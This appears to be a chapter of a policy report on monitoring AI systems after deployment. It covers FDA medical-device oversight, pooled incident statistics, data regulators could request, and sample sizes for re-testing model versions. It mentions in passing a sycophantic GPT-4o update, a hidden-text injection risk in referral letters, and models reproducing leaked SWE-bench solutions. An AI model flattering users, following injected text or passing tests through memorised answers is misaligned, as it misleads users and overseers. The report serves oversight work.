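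### A strong sector regulator at work

Medical devices show how much a sector regulator can do. On 3 December 2026, ECRI, an American healthcare safety nonprofit, announced that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had awarded it a contract to monitor how AI-enabled medical devices perform in real use (ECRI, 2026). The FDA had earlier asked for public comment on how to measure such performance. According to the FDA's *Methods and Tools for Effective Postmarket Monitoring*, its scientists are also developing tools to detect changes in the devices' input data and monitor the quality of their outputs.

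The FDA has authorised more than 1,600 AI-enabled devices. A group of American hospitals will supply ECRI with 12 months of data for public dashboards and evaluation reports. Yesil (2026) notes in *FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure* that ECRI will recruit hospitals until March 2027, so the dashboards will not be ready soon. 康 (2026) reports in *FDA 授權 AI 醫材突破 1,600 款 攜手 ECRI 建立醫院監控系統追蹤實測成效* that ECRI will also test selected devices in its own laboratory.

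A cross-sector body would struggle to oversee how hospitals use AI, because the work requires people who know how a hospital works. In Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026), ECRI's chief executive, Marcus Schabacker, gives the example of a rule that a doctor must look at every X-ray an AI system has interpreted. A brief glance would satisfy the rule, but the hospital would still not know how often doctors catch serious errors. To find out, it has to decide what the doctor should check and then audit the checks. Schabacker also wants hospitals to decide in advance who has the authority to take a device out of use.

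Even so, medical regulation still has large gaps. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched for trials of every AI device that the FDA had cleared by December 2025. Only 34 of the 1,357 devices had a link to a registered prospective trial, and researchers had evaluated only three on outcomes such as deaths or hospital readmissions. Price, in *Monitoring, Oversight, and Learning in Medical AI*, adds that many problems, such as worse performance for certain groups of patients, don't fit the usual reporting channels. A hospital that notices such a problem has no obvious way to tell other hospitals.

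In a small ECRI survey of 124 people, most of whom were responsible for quality, safety or compliance, 31% had seen an AI output in the past year that they believed was wrong or misleading, and 34% had not. The remaining 35% weren't sure, which is worrying given their jobs. Nine percent said that an AI error had reached a patient or affected a decision about care.

The tool respondents encountered most often was the ambient scribe, a note-taker like the one in the example. The FDA contract concerns medical devices, but software that only drafts notes usually counts as administrative and needs no FDA authorisation. Even a good system for monitoring devices could therefore miss the hospital product most likely to contain a language model. If ECRI did discover that a note-taker was dropping the word "not", it would also have no particular reason to warn a bank.

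### What pooling would reveal

A simple calculation shows what regulators could gain by combining their reports. Suppose ten sectors use products built on the same model, and each sector normally averages one incident a month. If incidents occur independently at an average rate of λ a month, the chance of exactly k incidents in a month is e^(−λ)λ^k/k! (the Poisson distribution).

Each regulator needs to decide how many incidents in a month should trigger an investigation. If it normally averages one incident a month and sets the threshold at four, the chance of a false alarm in a normal month is 1 − e^(−1)(1 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/6), or 1.9%. If a shared defect doubled the rate in every sector, each regulator would average two incidents a month, and its chance of reaching four in a given month would be only 14%. It would take seven months on average to notice.

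A central body that adds up all the reports normally expects ten incidents a month. If it sets its alarm at 16, it will get a false alarm in 5% of months. When the defect doubles the rate to 20, the body has an 84% chance of noticing in the first month. Pooling helps because random variation grows more slowly than the count itself. With one expected incident, the typical variation is about one, so a doubling looks like an ordinary bad month. With ten, it is about three, so ten extra incidents are easy to detect.

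| Situation | Regulator of one affected sector, alarm at 4 | At least one of ten regulators, alarm at 4 | Central body, alarm at 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defect (false alarms) | 2% | 17% | 5% |
| Rate doubles in all ten sectors | 14% | 79% | 84% |
| Rate doubles in one sector | 14% | 28% | 9% |
| Rate rises fivefold in one sector | 74% | 78% | 33% |

There is a 79% chance that at least one of the ten regulators will notice the shared defect, which is almost as high as the central body's chance. But each regulator can also have a false alarm, and in 17% of normal months at least one will start an investigation over nothing. If they all raise their alarm thresholds to five incidents, this falls to 4%, close to the central body's rate. Their chance of noticing the shared defect then falls to 42%, half that of the central body.

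The regulators might also misread a genuine alarm. With the defect present and alarms set at four, an average of 1.4 of the ten regulators would see an alarm in a given month. If the medical regulator called the others, most would say that nothing was wrong, and the medical regulator might reasonably conclude that the fault lay in hospitals.

A pooled count is poor at detecting a problem in one sector. If the rate doubles only in hospitals, the total rises from ten to eleven, and the central body's chance of an alarm is 9%, not much higher than in a normal month. Even if hospital incidents rise fivefold, the central body notices only 33% of the time, while the medical regulator notices 74%. The central body therefore needs separate figures for each sector as well as the total, and each regulator should keep its own alarm. With both kinds of alarm running, up to 22% of normal months would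 have a false alarm, so the first check after an alarm has to be quick and cheap.

The calculation assumes that the sectors define an incident in the same way and report every one, which is unlikely in practice. If they reported only one in ten, the central body would normally see one incident a month, and would be no better at noticing a doubling than a single sector is in the table. Even with full reporting, if the defect affected only three of the ten sectors, the body would have a 24% chance of noticing. The body also needs to know how much people use the model, because if use doubles, incidents will probably double even without a defect.

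### Which risks need a central view

A sector's regulator should deal with problems that come from the way that sector uses a product, but if a problem comes from the model itself, somebody should check whether other sectors have it too.

Whether a sector should pool its reports of problems in the model depends partly on how long it would take to notice one alone. A regulator needs about ten expected incidents to detect a doubling as reliably as the central body does above, so the delay in months is ten divided by the normal number of incidents a month. A sector with 20 incidents a month needs about two weeks and can monitor alone, as long as it passes on what it finds. A sector with one incident a month needs ten months, which is too long if the incidents are serious, so it should pool its reports. Larger changes take less time to detect. If the alarm is set at seven incidents, a regulator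 has a 79% chance of noticing a tripling over a period in which it would normally expect three.

Counting incidents is no use when a single one would be a disaster. For such risks, somebody has to examine the model directly, before release and after each major change, whichever sector might be harmed.

| Risk | Likely cause | Who needs to look |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors stop checking AI drafts | Working habits in hospitals | Medical regulator |
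| A CV screener favours men after fine-tuning on past hires | One firm's data | Employment regulator |
| The same applicants get rejected by every employer | Employers using the same or similar models | Employment regulator, with data from many employers |
| Products start to miss the word "not" | An update to the model | Central body, using counts from each sector |
| A chatbot flatters people who ask for personal advice | The model's training | Central body, since no sector regulator clearly covers it |
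| A model helps someone make a poison gas | The model's capabilities | Central body, through direct tests |

Often nobody will know at first whether an error comes from the model or the product built on it. A regulator can begin by giving the same input to the bare model, without the product's instructions, documents or fine-tuning. If the error still appears, the regulator should report it centrally at once, along with the model's version, so that others can look for it. If the error disappears, the fault probably lies in the product or in the way its parts work together, and the sector regulator should keep the case. It should still report the number of such errors centrally, because a similar fault in a second sector would be a reason to look at the model again.

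## Choosing what to measure

A body that pools reports from hospitals, employers and banks has to decide what to ask them for. If it asks only for a count of errors, it can't explain why errors increase. If it asks for everything, organizations will send late or careless figures, and the body will hold private data it doesn't need. Two groups of researchers have proposed ways to sort the information, one by its source and the other by the question it answers.

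### Tracing a harm to its cause

Stein and colleagues distinguish three kinds of information:

- **Integration and use of the model:** which firms and industries build on it, and how much they use it. The host usually has this.
- **Use of applications:** what people do with a particular product. The application developer usually has this.
- **Impacts and incidents:** what happens to people as a result. Someone often has to observe this from outside.

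They want governments to link data from hospitals, software firms and the companies that host the models. For example, suppose hospitals report 20 notes in one month in which the note-taker left out the word "not". The software firm drafted a million notes that month, so the reported error rate is 2 per 100,000, which may be normal. But the host had begun introducing a new version of the model, which wrote 200,000 of the notes and made 12 of the 20 errors. The new version's reported error rate is 6 per 100,000, compared with 1 per 100,000 for the old one. If both versions were equally reliable, the new one would make 12 or more of the 20 errors only about once in 10,000 times.

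Calculating each version's error rate requires error reports from the hospitals, the number of drafted notes from the software firm, and a record from the host of which version wrote each note. Even then, the new version will look worse than it is if the first hospitals to get it are also the most diligent at reporting errors. Comparing the two versions within the same hospital would help to rule this out.

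Stein and colleagues also want to link information to specific remedies. They cite research on healthcare, where incident reporting works best when it leads to standard corrective actions. This suggests asking whether anyone would act differently if a proposed figure changed. They expect governments to choose some of the wrong figures at first. A government would request a figure, analyse it, judge whether it was useful, and decide what to request next.

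### Six kinds of monitoring

Rao and colleagues wrote the report NIST AI 800-4 for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). They held three workshops in April and May 2025, one with 33 experts from federal agencies, one with 26 invited outside experts and one with 157 people. About 200 of the participants came from outside government. Rao and colleagues also reviewed 87 papers, and sorted passages from the papers and comments from the workshops into six kinds of monitoring.

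| Kind | What it asks | Example from the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Does the note-taker keep the word "not"? |
| Operations | Is the service consistent? | How often is the note-taker unavailable? |
| Human factors | How well do people and the system work together? | Do doctors still correct the drafts? |
| Security | Can somebody attack or misuse it? | Can text hidden in a referral letter change the note? |
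| Compliance | Does it follow laws and other rules? | Does the hospital keep the records it has to keep? |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it have wide effects on people, good or bad? | Do patients with certain accents get worse notes everywhere? |

Human factors made up a larger share of the workshop comments than of the papers, and the reverse was true of security. Rao and colleagues suggest that researchers may be neglecting human factors. Participants wanted to know, for example, who uses a system and how their behaviour changes as they get used to it. Asking users is a difficult way to find this out. One participant warned that people ignore pop-up surveys unless they are unhappy.

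For functionality, participants worried less about what to measure than about how to measure it. A major barrier is the lack of correct answers to compare outputs with. In real use, these answers often arrive late or are expensive to obtain, and sometimes they never arrive. The employer in the example can find out how well the people it hired perform, but not how the rejected applicants would have performed.

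Other problems affected all six kinds. There are no agreed standards for monitoring methods, and firms have little incentive to share what they find. Monitoring is expensive, qualified staff are scarce, and the systems change quickly. Participants also mentioned the streetlight effect, in which people study whatever they have data on, and Goodhart's law, that a measure tends to stop being informative once people are under pressure to improve it. If a hospital rewarded doctors for correcting drafts, for instance, they would probably make many trivial corrections, such as moving commas.

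These findings come from what interested experts said, so they can't show how common each problem is. They are still a useful list of things to ask about before setting up a monitoring programme.

To keep the task manageable, Rao and colleagues covered only the AI system and the components that interact with it directly. They left out economic trends, indicators of how society is doing, and the spread of AI through the economy. Their category of "large-scale impacts" therefore covers properties of a system, not measures such as national unemployment.

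This is sensible for a hospital that monitors its own note-taker, but a central body needs some of what they excluded. It can't work out which regulators to warn about a defect unless it knows which sectors use the model. The three-way division by Stein and colleagues works better for this purpose.

Tanjaya and Pratt want developers to support research on indicators of employment and environmental impact, but they accept that it may be impossible to attribute such effects to a specific model. National statistics offices are better placed than developers to collect these indicators, and the US Census Bureau already surveys businesses about their use of AI.

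### What to ask for, and from whom

Stein and colleagues list nine data points that governments could start to request. They chose them partly because similar information has been useful in other regulated industries.

| Data point | Usual holder | Use | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of users and volume of requests | Host | Shows how widespread AI use is and how fast it grows | Coarse, and a survey may be enough |
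| Volume by industry code | Host | Shows which critical sectors rely heavily on a model | May reveal gaps in the market to competitors |
| Volume by region | Host | Allows comparison of AI use with local economic outcomes | May reveal gaps in the market to competitors |
| Downtime | Host | Helps to limit harm from outages | Hosts already compete to avoid outages |
| Purpose of requests, such as CV screening | Application developer | Shows which uses regulators should deal with first | May reveal gaps in the market to competitors |
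| Access to tools, such as a web browser | Application developer | Shows how far a product could act by itself | The choice of tools may be a trade secret |
| Anonymised chat logs, with consent | Application developer | Supports research on flattery, over-reliance and failed safeguards | Privacy, and people who agree to share may not be typical |
| Refused requests and closed accounts | No single holder | Shows the scale of misuse and whether safeguards work | Rewards firms for detecting less, and may inform attackers |
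| Incidents | No single holder | Helps to prevent repeats | Costs of compliance, and difficulty in defining an incident |

Traffic totals by industry code can be misleading, because the code describes the company that pays the host, which may not be the company that uses the product. In the example, both software firms would probably have the code for software publishing, so medical notes and job applications would appear in one "software" total. Only the bank's traffic would be under the right sector. To fix this, application developers have to report which sectors they sell to.

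Volume is also hard to interpret if the host measures it in tokens. If a model starts giving much shorter answers, as GPT-4 did to the prime-number questions, the token count falls even though people ask just as many questions. A count of notes, applications and letters would be a better basis for an error rate.

Downtime deserves attention even though competition already encourages each host to avoid outages, because competition doesn't reveal which services would fail together. The note-taker and the complaints system share a host, so one outage could stop both, even if the model has no defect, while the CV screener would keep running. To identify such overlaps, a regulator needs the time of each outage and a list of the products affected, because a monthly total of lost minutes wouldn't show them. In finance, the UK's Financial Conduct Authority already monitors how reliably payment services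 stay available.

Misuse figures are the easiest to misread. A host that closes few accounts for misuse may have honest customers, or it may not be looking hard. The figures mean little unless the host also explains how it searches for misuse.

Chat logs contain the most detail and carry the greatest risk to privacy. Removing names may not be enough, since the time and details of a conversation can help identify the person. Researchers have developed ways to summarise logs without reading each one, but a regulator should first check whether a simple count would answer its question.

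The list omits the model's version, although the calculation about the missing "not" depends on it. The FDA has dealt with a similar problem for medical devices. It keeps a database of their unique identifiers, with the name, model and version of each product, so that it can track a device throughout its life.

In *AI Model Registries*, McKernon, Glasser and colleagues (2024) propose something similar for AI. Each country would have a central database of the most capable models, and developers would have to register a model before releasing it to the public. An entry would include the developer's identity, the model's size, the computing power and data used in training, its functions, the results of evaluations, and a summary of how the developer monitors the model after release. Registration would not be a licence, and developers would mostly submit information they already have.

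As designed, however, the registry would not be detailed enough to trace a defect. Developers would confirm or update their entries twice a year, but OpenAI released and withdrew the sycophantic version of GPT-4o within a week. McKernon and colleagues also set the entry threshold above the models available in September 2024, and would let developers group related models into families and keep full information only on the most capable. A small model behind a hospital note-taker might have no entry of its own. These choices limit the burden on developers and suit a registry meant to tell governments what the leading developers are building. To use the registry for monitoring, a government would need to add a dated list of versions and a list of the products that use each one.

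### What developers already publish

Tanjaya and Pratt looked at how far 12 organisations had adopted certain practices by November 2024. Seven of the organisations offered open models and five offered restricted access. The report, for the nonprofit Partnership on AI, groups the practices under four headings:

- **Sharing usage information.** At most three of the 12 reported usage by region, sector or purpose, and the same was true of information about products built on their models. None had tools for sharing activity logs with trusted outsiders.
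- **Supporting research on effects on society.** Most had announced funding or other resources for this. Few reported indicators of their own on employment or the environment.
- **Reporting incidents and policy violations.** Between four and six monitored for these, but few published summaries of what they found. None systematically reported AI incidents to a third party.
- **Sharing user feedback.** Most had a way for users to send feedback. Few explained what happened to it afterwards.

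Tanjaya and Pratt found significant progress only where developers had a business reason for it. Feedback, for example, is useful for training. Developers generally collected information about their models in use but did not share it.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), a later and more detailed survey, had similar results. It scored 13 companies on whether they disclosed each of 100 pieces of information about their main model as of May 2025. Two researchers scored each item independently and agreed 89% of the time. The average company scored about 41 out of 100.

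Companies averaged 25% on usage data, which covers how much a model is used, for what purposes and where. Writer scored 100%, IBM 80% and Anthropic 60%, while Alibaba, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, Mistral and xAI scored zero. The average was 29% on impact, which covers the products that use the model and the kinds of customers behind them, and 43% on post-deployment monitoring. The monitoring category mostly covers whether a company has channels for outsiders to report flaws, protects researchers who look for them, and discloses incidents, so a company could score well on it without publishing any error rates.

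Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), by members of the same team, lists the use of models and their impact on society among four topics on which the whole industry is opaque. The average score on the team's index fell 17 points from 58 in 2024, but this does not measure how much less the industry discloses, because only nine of the 100 indicators stayed the same and the team made several of the others stricter. Participation also fell. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 30% of the companies that the team contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74% the year before. Some companies did become more secretive. AI21 Labs, for instance, stopped disclosing how much computing power it used for training.

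The high scores of IBM and Writer are more informative, because they show that a company can publish usage data and stay in business. Both sell mainly to other businesses, though, and a company with a consumer chatbot may have more to lose by doing so. Scores may have changed since May 2025.

All 13 companies published a log of changes to their models, which is the most encouraging result for tracing defects. But six of them, including Amazon and Meta, had not published a protocol for numbering and retiring versions. Wan and colleagues say this can make it hard for other firms to be sure they are using the right version.

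A regulator can also use information that companies don't publish. Tanjaya and Pratt point out that some information should go only to trusted parties, to protect privacy or security. For example, a bank might give its regulator figures that it wouldn't make public.

### A minimum set for the three products

Eight measures would be enough to start with for the note-taker, the CV screener and the complaints system. Somebody would act on the results of each.

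| Item | Who supplies it | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Register of products, with the model, version, host, sector, purpose and tools of each | Application developers | Who else might have this problem? |
| Dated log of changes to models, prompts and filters | Developer, host and application developers | What changed before the errors began? |
| Number of notes, applications and letters each month, by model version | Application developers | Are errors more common, or has use grown? |
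| Errors found in a random sample of outputs | Hospital, employers and bank | How often is the product wrong? |
| Share of outputs that staff correct or reject | Hospital, employers and bank | Do people still check the output? |
| Incidents, with the date, product and model version | Hospital, employers and bank | Who has come to harm, and does the problem follow the model? |
| Share of applicants who pass the screener, by group | Employers | Does it treat some groups worse? |
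| Start and end of each outage | Host | Which services fail together? |

The random sample and the share of corrections are most useful together. Suppose that 5% of draft notes contain an error and doctors correct all of them. A year later, doctors correct only 2% of drafts. The correction rate alone can't show whether the product has improved or doctors have stopped reading carefully. If 2% of the sampled drafts now contain errors, the product has improved. If 5% still do, doctors are missing three out of five errors, which then go into medical records.

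Most of the new work would be checking the sample. If each note takes five minutes to compare with the recording, 300 notes would take 25 hours a month. The hospitals that use the product could share this work, since one sample across all of them gives the product's overall error rate. They would need a larger sample to compare hospitals with one another. Most of the other items should take little extra work, because software firms probably already count their output for billing, and hosts record their outages.

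A sample of this size would find only common errors. If the model misses a negation in one of every 500 notes, a sample of 300 has a 45% chance of containing at least one such error. Rarer faults will come to light mainly through incident reports, so the set needs these as well as the sample.

Pass rates by group are the only item specific to one sector, and they are awkward to collect. An employer can't compare them unless it records applicants' sex and ethnicity, which many applicants would rather not give. Without those records, nobody would notice if the screener favoured men after fine-tuning on past hiring decisions. The employment regulator could receive totals for each group without seeing any individual's record.

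The set leaves out several data points that Stein and colleagues propose. Volume by region would add little for these products, and the total number of users would add nothing beyond the count of notes and letters. Chat logs should stay with the firms unless they are needed for a particular investigation. Refused requests and closed accounts matter less here, because the users are mostly employees doing a set task. A general chatbot would need a different set, because misuse would be a serious concern and there would be no deployer to check a sample. Somebody would have to study the conversations to notice a fault such as GPT-4o's flattery.

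If the bank moves its complaints system to an open-weight model on its own servers, it also becomes the host and has to supply the host's items. Its entry in the register then matters more, because when the developer repairs a defect, the register may be the only way to find out that the bank still needs the new version.

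## Re-testing a model already in use

Most of the measures in that minimum set reveal an error only after it has reached a hospital, an employer or a bank. Re-testing can reveal some errors sooner, because a tester can question a new version of the model on the day it appears, or before customers get it. The tester fixes the version and settings, chooses the questions, decides what will trigger a new round, runs the test, compares the versions and reports the result.

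NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), completed in July, is the most widely agreed guidance on how to run such tests. NAAIMES is a network of government AI institutes from Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US. The guidance covers automated tests of capability, in which software grades the answers, often with the help of another AI model. It is for people who use existing tests, so it doesn't explain how to write new ones or interpret the results. It also leaves out tests of a model's safeguards, of how it tends to behave, and of agents, which are AI systems that use tools to carry out tasks in many steps. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the network's next guidance will focus particularly on agents.

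### Fixing the version and settings

Testers need to record the model's exact version, host, system prompt, tools and any filters, because its name alone doesn't identify what they tested. They also need to record how long the model may reason before it answers and its "temperature", which controls the randomness in its choice of words. NAAIMES recommends giving the test its own version number too, and keeping every question, answer and grade, because nobody can recheck an average score later without them. *The Moving Target* (2026), which compares successive releases of open-weight chat models, fixes the model's revision, its numerical precision, a sample of 200 questions and three wordings of each prompt.

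A model's settings can affect test results more than the change the tester is looking for. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, fine-tuned a small open-weight model on medical advice, three quarters of it subtly harmful. The model gave harmful answers to 2% of new medical questions when it reasoned before answering, and to 42% with reasoning switched off. A firm that makes a note-taker might well switch reasoning off to save time and money, so its hospitals would learn very little from a test with reasoning on. The tester should use the same settings as customers, and test with reasoning both on and off if customers differ.

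Whether to use the same prompt for both versions depends on the purpose of the test. A hospital that wants to know whether its notes will change should keep its prompt. But a tester who wants to know whether a new version could help somebody make a weapon should look for the prompt that works best with each version, since an attacker would do the same. NAAIMES allows both approaches, as long as the grading stays the same and testers improve their prompts on different questions from those used in the test. The dispute over GPT-4 and prime numbers came largely from confusing these two purposes.

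### Choosing the questions

The test needs a core of questions that stays the same from round to round, so that results can be compared over the years. It also needs a private set that changes each round, because developers may train on older questions, on purpose or by accident. *RADE* (2026) recommends this combination for every update. New questions may be harder than the ones they replace, so the tester should also run them on the old version of the model before the host retires it.

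Testers have to send their private questions to the host to get answers, so the questions don't stay entirely private. The contract should therefore forbid the host and the developer from training on them. Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI already promise not to train on independent evaluators' test runs without permission.

The remaining questions should come from people who work in each sector. Suppose an update makes the note-taker miss a negation in one more note per 500. Its accuracy falls by 0.2 percentage points, and a general test on which the model scores about 90% would need about 356,000 questions per version to detect that drop reliably. But doctors could write a test of 200 difficult notes with double negatives and long lists of allergies. If the old version got nearly all of these right and the new one failed one in ten, the test would show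 about 20 errors right away.

Recruiters could write pairs of CVs that differ only in the applicant's sex, and bank staff could write letters in which customers deny having approved a payment. Evaluators should run these test cases on the finished product as well as on the model alone. The Singapore AI Safety Institute points out in *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) that people experience the risks of AI through applications, while much evaluation research has focused on models.

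### When to test again

| Trigger | What it is good for | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar | Slow or unannounced changes | With a test every six months, a change goes unnoticed for three months on average |
| Model update | Changes made by the developer, ideally before customers get them | The developer has to announce the update |
| New tool or longer reasoning | Extra capability without a new model | Application developers may add these without telling anyone |
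| Incident | Problems that earlier tests missed | Somebody has already come to harm, or nearly did |
| Jump in use | New users and new tasks | The existing questions may not cover the new use |

An update is the best trigger for a re-test if the tester hears of it in time, because it is the only trigger that regularly allows testing before anyone is affected. After an incident, the tester should turn the case into a question and add it to the core set. After a jump in use, the tester should first write new questions, because passing the old ones again would show little about how the model handles what the new users are doing.

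The EU sets out triggers in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the voluntary Code of Practice. This applies only to models with systemic risk, and its drafters assumed that about 5 to 15 developers would be subject to it. It has two levels of testing. Developers run lighter tests at trigger points that they define themselves, for example by time, amount of training or number of users. They carry out a full risk assessment before a model goes on the market, and again if they have reason to believe that their case for its safety no longer holds. The reasons include:

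- further training, new tools or more computing power when the model runs have materially changed what it can do or tends to do;
- people use the model, or build it into products, in materially different ways;
- the model or a similar one has been involved in a serious incident or a near miss;
- new findings cast doubt on the earlier tests, or much better tests have become available;
- a condition that the developer itself had listed as undermining its case has come about.

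If a deliberate change to the model prompted the assessment, the developer has to finish it before releasing the change. For its most capable models, the developer must also send the EU's AI Office an updated report at least every six months. It can skip the report if the model hasn't changed, if a more capable one will replace it within a month, or if the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" than one already assessed.

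These triggers are sensible, but most depend on the developer noticing that a change is "material". OpenAI, for example, expected users to find the sycophantic GPT-4o update fairly subtle. A developer that wants to skip a six-monthly report because its model hasn't changed also needs to test it for evidence of that. The Code is mainly about weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of control, so an update that made a model drop the word "not" from medical notes would probably not meet any of its triggers, and sector regulators need their own.

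A cheap automatic check can look for unannounced changes between scheduled tests. Before a model writes a token, it calculates a probability for each possible one, and some hosts share the highest of these probabilities with users. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes a method that sends a very short request every hour and checks whether the probabilities have shifted. Over more than four months, it monitored 189 services from 10 companies and found 37 likely changes at seven of the companies. The rate ranged from 2.2 changes per service per year at Fireworks to none at OpenAI. Checking one service hourly would cost about 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1 prices, compared with $332 for a method that uses exam questions.

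The probabilities can't show whether a change matters to a patient or a bank customer. A detected shift should lead to a short test on part of the core, and to a full round of testing only if the short test finds something.

### How many questions

Suppose the old version answers 90% of medical questions correctly and the new one 87%. With 100 questions for each version, chance alone typically moves the difference between the two scores by about 4.5 points, so the test could not reliably detect a fall of 3 points.

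To work out how many questions are enough, the tester first chooses two error rates. A common choice is a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed, and an 80% chance of detecting a real change, which statisticians call 80% power. These correspond to the values 1.96 and 0.84 on the normal curve. If p₁ and p₂ are the two true accuracies, the number of questions for each version is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

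For a fall from 90% to 87%, this gives 7.85 × 0.203 / 0.0009, or about 1,770 questions. Because the size of the fall is squared, detecting a fall half as large takes roughly four times as many questions. With 200 questions, the test would reliably detect a fall from 90% only if it were about 10 percentage points or more.

Testing ten sectors separately also makes false alarms more likely. If each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, there is a 40% chance of at least one across the ten when nothing has changed. The simplest correction is to divide the 5% by ten. The value 1.96 then becomes 2.81, and the test needs about 3,000 questions per sector, or 30,000 for each version. *evalci* (2026), a free software library, uses a slightly more efficient correction called Holm's procedure. It applies the correction to every comparison, so a tester can't report only the convenient ones.

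The tester can cut these numbers a great deal by giving both versions the same questions. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) explains that some questions are easy for both versions and others are hard for both, so when each version gets its own questions, part of the difference in scores comes from which one got the harder set. With the same questions, only answers that change from right to wrong, or wrong to right, affect the comparison.

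Suppose 5% of answers change from right to wrong and 2% from wrong to right, again a net fall of 3 points. By Miller's formula, the test needs 7.85 × (0.05 + 0.02 − 0.03²) / 0.03², or about 600 questions, a third as many as before. With the correction for ten sectors, it needs about 1,020 per sector. The reduction is smaller if the new version behaves very differently from the old one. If 10% of answers changed from right to wrong and 7% from wrong to right, detecting the same net fall would take nearly 1,500 questions in a single sector.

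| Design | Questions for one sector | Questions per sector, for ten sectors |
|---|---|---|
| Different questions for each version | 1,770 | 3,000 |
| Same questions, 7% of answers change | 600 | 1,020 |

A defect shared across sectors is easier to find than a fault in one sector, because the tester can also combine the results. Ten sectors with 1,020 questions each provide 10,200 questions, enough to detect an overall fall of about 0.7 points if 7% of answers change. A fall of that size would be far too small to detect in any one sector.

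All these figures assume that the questions are independent. Ten questions about each of 60 consultations don't count as 600 independent questions, because a model that misunderstands a consultation may get all ten wrong. On one reading test with many questions per passage, Miller found that the true uncertainty was about three times what the simple formula gives, which is equivalent to having a ninth as many questions.

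### Running the test and comparing the versions

The tester should start with a small trial run to find mistakes in the set-up, then test both versions at the same time on the same servers. Kaplan found that an unchanged model's scores varied by up to about 3 points between servers, which is as large as the drop in the calculation above.

It also helps to run the old version twice, because any difference between those two runs is noise. Without this check, a single failure is easy to misread. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) describes a database function written by Claude Sonnet 4 that passed every test one day and failed one the next. This suggested that the host had silently changed the model, but the failure may also have been ordinary variation between answers. Setting the temperature to zero doesn't remove this variation completely, according to NAAIMES, and it makes the test less like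 real use.

A useful first comparison is the share of questions on which the outcome changed. *RADE* recommends this measure for outcomes such as answering, declining or passing the case to a person. In the example with 600 questions, 42 grades would change, 30 for the worse and 12 for the better. If the versions were equally good, a split this uneven would occur less than 1% of the time. One person can read 42 pairs of answers in an afternoon and will probably notice if most of the new errors involve the word "not".

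The tester should also compare the versions on each type of question. Kaplan first tested seven dimensions of behaviour with a few questions each. The overall score didn't move, but one dimension had fallen by about 18 points. He then wrote new questions for the dimensions that had moved most and found that the same dimension had fallen by 12 points. The largest of several results normally shrinks somewhat when it is tested again, so a surprising fall should lead to a second test with new questions before anyone withdraws a product.

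Re-testing should also check the format of the answers. *Test Before You Deploy* reports that some versions of Claude added explanations to code or wrapped the output in extra data. Changes like these could stop a bank's software from reading the replies, even if a general accuracy score stayed the same.

The report should give the versions and settings, the number of questions, the results for each sector and the uncertainty. "No change found" means little unless the report states how large a change the test could have missed. The French institute in the NAAIMES network advises evaluators to decide before testing which results would change their next step. For example, a hospital might decide to keep the old version if accuracy on allergies falls by more than one point. The Canadian institute argues for maximum transparency, except for details that would help attackers or let test questions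 leak.

### SWE-bench Verified and its replacement

A test can stop working while its scores still look reasonable. In SWE-bench Verified, models had to repair 500 real faults from open-source software projects, and hidden tests checked each repair. OpenAI created this version in 2024, after three engineers had reviewed each of 1,699 candidate problems. Developers used it widely to show progress in programming. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) announced in February that the company had stopped reporting scores on it.

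One reason was that the hidden tests rejected good repairs. OpenAI audited 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and found that 59.4% had serious flaws. Some tests, for example, required a specific function name that the instructions never mentioned. About 82 of the 500 problems were flawed, so a model that solved all the others would score about 84%. The best score had already risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, which left little room for legitimate improvement.

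The other reason was that the problems had leaked. They and their solutions were public, and every leading model OpenAI tested could reproduce some of them. Given only a problem's identification number, Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of the problem and its solution. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible without inside knowledge, and in one case its reasoning mentioned the release notes for a later version of the software.

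OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement but later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the best score on the public part of the benchmark rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. If that estimate is right, a model that scores 80.3% must be passing at least a third of the broken tasks, some of which have tests so lax that an incomplete repair passes. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* adds that the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the test because some models copied solutions from the projects' own records.

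Signs that test questions have leaked include a model scoring much better on the old core questions than on new ones of similar difficulty, completing a question from its first few words, and correctly answering questions it shouldn't be able to. A regulator should have a replacement test ready and run it alongside the old one for a few rounds, so that results can still be compared over time after the old test is retired.

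A test that has become too easy is a smaller problem, at least for finding faults. When every version scores near 100%, the test can't show which is best or whether a dangerous ability is still growing, but it is more sensitive to a decline. If each version gets different questions, detecting a fall from 99% to 96% takes about 420 questions per version, compared with 1,770 for a fall from 90% to 87%. Easy questions can stay in the core as long as they haven't leaked.

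### Graders that change

If the grader is an AI model, its developer may update it too. Scores then change even though the tested model is the same. The tester can detect this by keeping old answers, having the grader mark them again each round, and checking whether their grades change.

The rest of the set-up can have the same effect. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* reports that models' scores rose significantly after the group upgraded its tools, test environment and token limits for that test in February 2026. Epoch AI handled this well by giving the test a new version number, rerunning the most important models and leaving the older results off its main graph.

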